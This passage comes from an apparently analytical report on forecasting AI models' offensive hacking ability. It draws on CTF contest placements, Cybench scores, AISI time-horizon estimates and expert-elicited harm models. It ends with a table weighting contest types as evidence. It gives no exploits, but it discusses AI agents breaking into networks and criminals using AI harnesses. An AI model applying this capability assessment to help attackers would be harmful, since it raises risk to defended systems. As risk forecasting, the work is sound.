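With b equal to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes at 80% corresponds to about an hour at 50%, so it doesn't mean that models got worse after mid-2025.

The estimates agree much better about the doubling time than about the horizon. This makes sense because if a researcher's human times are all ten times too short, every model's horizon is too, but the growth from one model to the next is unaffected. A forecaster can therefore put more trust in the trend than in any single horizon. The change in AISI's estimate still matters a lot, because doubling every eight months multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9.

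AISI recalculated the 4.7-month figure leaving out one model at a time and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend. It also says its fitted curve is not a prediction.

Contest data from 2026 may be unsuitable for this method because so many people now use AI. Kearns and colleagues found that first solves of hard picoCTF challenges came about eight times as fast in 2026. A forecaster who used the new times would give an agent about an eighth of the credit for the same solve and conclude that its horizon was much shorter. Solve times from supervised tests, or from contests held before about 2025, are safer.

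### Successes last and failures expire

A success achieved without a leaked solution or undeclared help is close to a lower bound on what an AI can do. An agent that takes over a network this way has shown that it can do so under those conditions, and its successors probably can too. One success in ten attempts doesn't show that the agent is reliable, but it may be enough for an attacker who can try ten times.

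A failure sets a much weaker upper bound on capability, because the same model may succeed with a larger budget. AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models on two of AISI's ranges, reports that performance improved steadily as the computing budget was multiplied, with no sign of a plateau.

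Some other failures no longer occur with newer models. According to Sperisen and colleagues, non-experts using these models can now solve all the challenges that defeated people using August 2025 chatbots in RAND's earlier study.

The horizon curve gives a rough idea of how quickly a failure goes out of date. If b is 1, an AI with a one-hour horizon will fail a four-hour challenge four times out of five. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the best AI will have an even chance of solving the same challenge after about nine months, and an 80% chance after about 19. A forecast made in December therefore shouldn't give much weight to a failure from the spring.

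AISI estimates that the best models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months in its earlier tests. If that gap holds, capabilities that only a restricted model has today will be available to most attackers within about half a year, however well its developer protects it.

### Tests near their ceiling

Cybench used to be a good way to follow progress. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* cites it first among the public signs that models were getting better at offence. The best score rose from 35% in late 2024 to 82% at the end of 2025. Muse Spark 1.1 has since scored 92.9%, so later models can improve on it by fewer than three of the 40 challenges.

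Another high score is now weak evidence of anything new. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 98% of AIs with some operational ability would score above 90%, as would 90% of current AIs without it. The likelihood ratio is 1.09, so a forecaster who gave an AI a 20% chance of having that ability would raise it to 21%. A low score from a well-built agent would be more informative, since almost any good model should do better.

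AISI's time horizons have run into the same problem. Its longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI reports that Mythos solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the results comparable over time, but it also makes the published horizons understate what the models can do.

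### Forecasts that have resolved

Few people have published forecasts of AI placements in live contests, but one survey included a forecast about contest challenges. AI Digest's survey on AI progress, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, had 421 respondents, according to Dean and Lifland's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). The survey's median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 on Cybench, a benchmark of contest challenges, was 62%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The actual best score was 82%.

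Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they weren't sceptics. They were about right on two of the survey's other benchmarks and fairly close on another two. Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the miss on Cybench, based on the reasons that some of them gave. Some respondents argued from the difficulty of the challenges instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny. The second mistake is also relevant to contests, where companies have been quite willing to announce that their AI is good at hacking.

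Some staff of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did particularly well on the Cybench question. But the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also says that the three staff members it names did worst on questions where they had overestimated progress. Their success on Cybench may therefore reflect a general expectation of fast progress more than special insight into hacking.

The median respondent to the same survey gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cyber risk from low to medium during 2025, which it did. The forecast was respectable, but it concerned a company's judgement about its models rather than harm from attacks.

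After Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, Anthropic staff informally predicted that it would do badly at the DEF CON qualifier a week later, and it did. The two contests were similar and the model hadn't changed, so this was about the easiest prediction one could make from a placement. Palisade was less successful at predicting how hard the AI vs. Humans contest would be for the agents.

Some forecasts are hard to check. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) projected a "hacking horizon", the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a team of five top professionals. Dean derived it from projected Cybench scores, then adjusted for contest challenges being easier than real hacking. But the projected scores are for the best model inside any AI company, released or not, so public results can't settle whether those scores were right.

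### From test scores to estimates of harm

A forecaster who knows exactly what an AI can do still has to work out how much damage it would cause. Researchers have tried to estimate this by asking experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large American company and now has to develop and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of succeeding at this step without AI at 25%. In a two-hour online workshop, security experts estimated how much that chance would rise if the group had an AI whose hardest solvable task was a particular Cybench challenge.

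The experts considered five challenges, which had taken the fastest human teams from seven minutes to five and a half hours. They estimated that early 2025 models raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve nearly all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

The experts worked in two groups that reached very different conclusions. For an AI that could solve a challenge that takes about four hours, the three remaining members of one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while both remaining members of the other said 33%. The first group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so such an AI would help them a lot. The second thought that isolated puzzles are unlike the messy work of building malware, and that few people know how to use an AI well for it. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more CTFs won't resolve this disagreement, and recommend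 experiments that measure how much AI helps people with realistic tasks.

The second group's point about scarce expertise looks weaker now that criminals can use ready-made harnesses such as Artex, but its point about messy work still holds. The workshop also had only five usable sets of estimates for the harder challenges, and some participants felt drawn to raise their answers each time because the challenges came in order of difficulty. Models now solve nearly all of Cybench, so the 40% to 65% estimate is no longer hypothetical, but checking it would require a record of how often such groups fail, and nobody has published one.

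A larger study followed in December. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from ransomware to the disruption of infrastructure. For each one they calculated:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The estimates are so uncertain because they multiply several numbers together, so modest disagreements about each one can produce a large disagreement about the total. In an invented case with 100 attackers, each making ten attempts a year with a 5% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, the expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of the four numbers by half, the harm rises to $253 million, about five times as much.

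Nine experts gave estimates for one of the nine attacks. Language models playing the part of experts generated estimates at scale, which one human expert reviewed. The two sets of estimates were similar for the chance of success. For the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, the models' estimates of AI's effect were often much lower than the human experts' estimates, which varied widely. For seven of the nine attacks, the calculation indicated that AI available at the time increased the expected harm.

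Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree. Even without the numbers, the formula helps a forecaster see that a contest placement is direct evidence about only one of its four parts, the chance of success, and about only some of the steps in that part. A cheap agent could also increase the number of attempts, but a forecaster would learn that from its cost, not its rank. Sperisen and colleagues point out that a CTF also doesn't measure how much AI helps defenders.

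### Clear to policymakers or obsolete as evidence

One argument for live contests comes from Petrov and Volkov, who think policymakers can understand a comparison with people more easily than a benchmark score. Anthropic adds that a contest gives "an honest snapshot" of a model, because a few days isn't long enough to improve it. The link to real hacking could also seem obvious before language models. Schneier (2022), in *Robot Hacking Games*, described CTFs in which teams attack each other as "a controlled setting for what computer hackers do in real life".

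Several people who know the contests well now think the rankings have lost their meaning. kabir says open scoreboards no longer measure human skill and aren't a particularly good measure of AI skill either, because most of the software needed to run many agents is freely available. Debono says a Jeopardy-style leaderboard increasingly measures how many tokens a team can afford. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call such contests "a solved game" and want organisers to switch to attack-defence formats.

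Kabir and Debono mainly worry about whether contests are fair and worth playing, which is a different question from whether they inform a forecast. If a team can win with free software and a large budget, the ranking is a poor guide to who is the best hacker. But it still helps a forecaster to know that these are enough to win, because attackers can get both.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' argument is harder to accept as it stands. They present CAI's placements as proof of its dominance, but also say that the metric has become meaningless as a proxy for real security capability. The placements can show that CAI is good at contests, but if the second claim is right, customers shouldn't infer much else from them. Switching to attack-defence contests wouldn't necessarily help, because service points decided nearly all the wins in the matches between Claude agents.

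The critics are right that ranks in easy open contests are now weak evidence of an AI's ability, and that they mislead people because they are so easy to understand. But dismissing contests altogether would go too far. When an agent solves a new, difficult challenge alone, that is still evidence of its ability, whatever its rank. Policymakers can understand "solved a problem that took professionals ten hours" at least as easily as "top 5%".

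The weights below are rough judgements for December 2026. They assume the developers disclosed the details of their entry, and they should be lower if the developers chose which results to announce.

| Contest type | Claim it bears on | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy or open Jeopardy-style | The AI can solve standard puzzles quickly and cheaply | Very low for a high rank | Many agents now solve nearly everything, whatever their other abilities |
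| Expert Jeopardy-style | The AI can solve new and difficult technical problems | Moderate for a high rank, low for a poor one | Few weak systems could do well, but many attacks don't need this skill |
| Attack-defence | The AI can attack while keeping its own systems running | Low, unless organisers publish attack points separately | Keeping services running can decide the result |
| Contests that penalise detection | The AI can break in without being noticed | High, if AI systems enter | Other contests hardly test this |
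| Exploit contests on real software | The AI can exploit unknown flaws in products it chose | High for that claim, low for a whole attack | The flaws have no published solutions, but nobody is defending the target |
| Bug bounty rankings | The AI can find flaws across many targets | Low for the rank, moderate for accepted serious reports | Points reward volume, and people may check the reports first |
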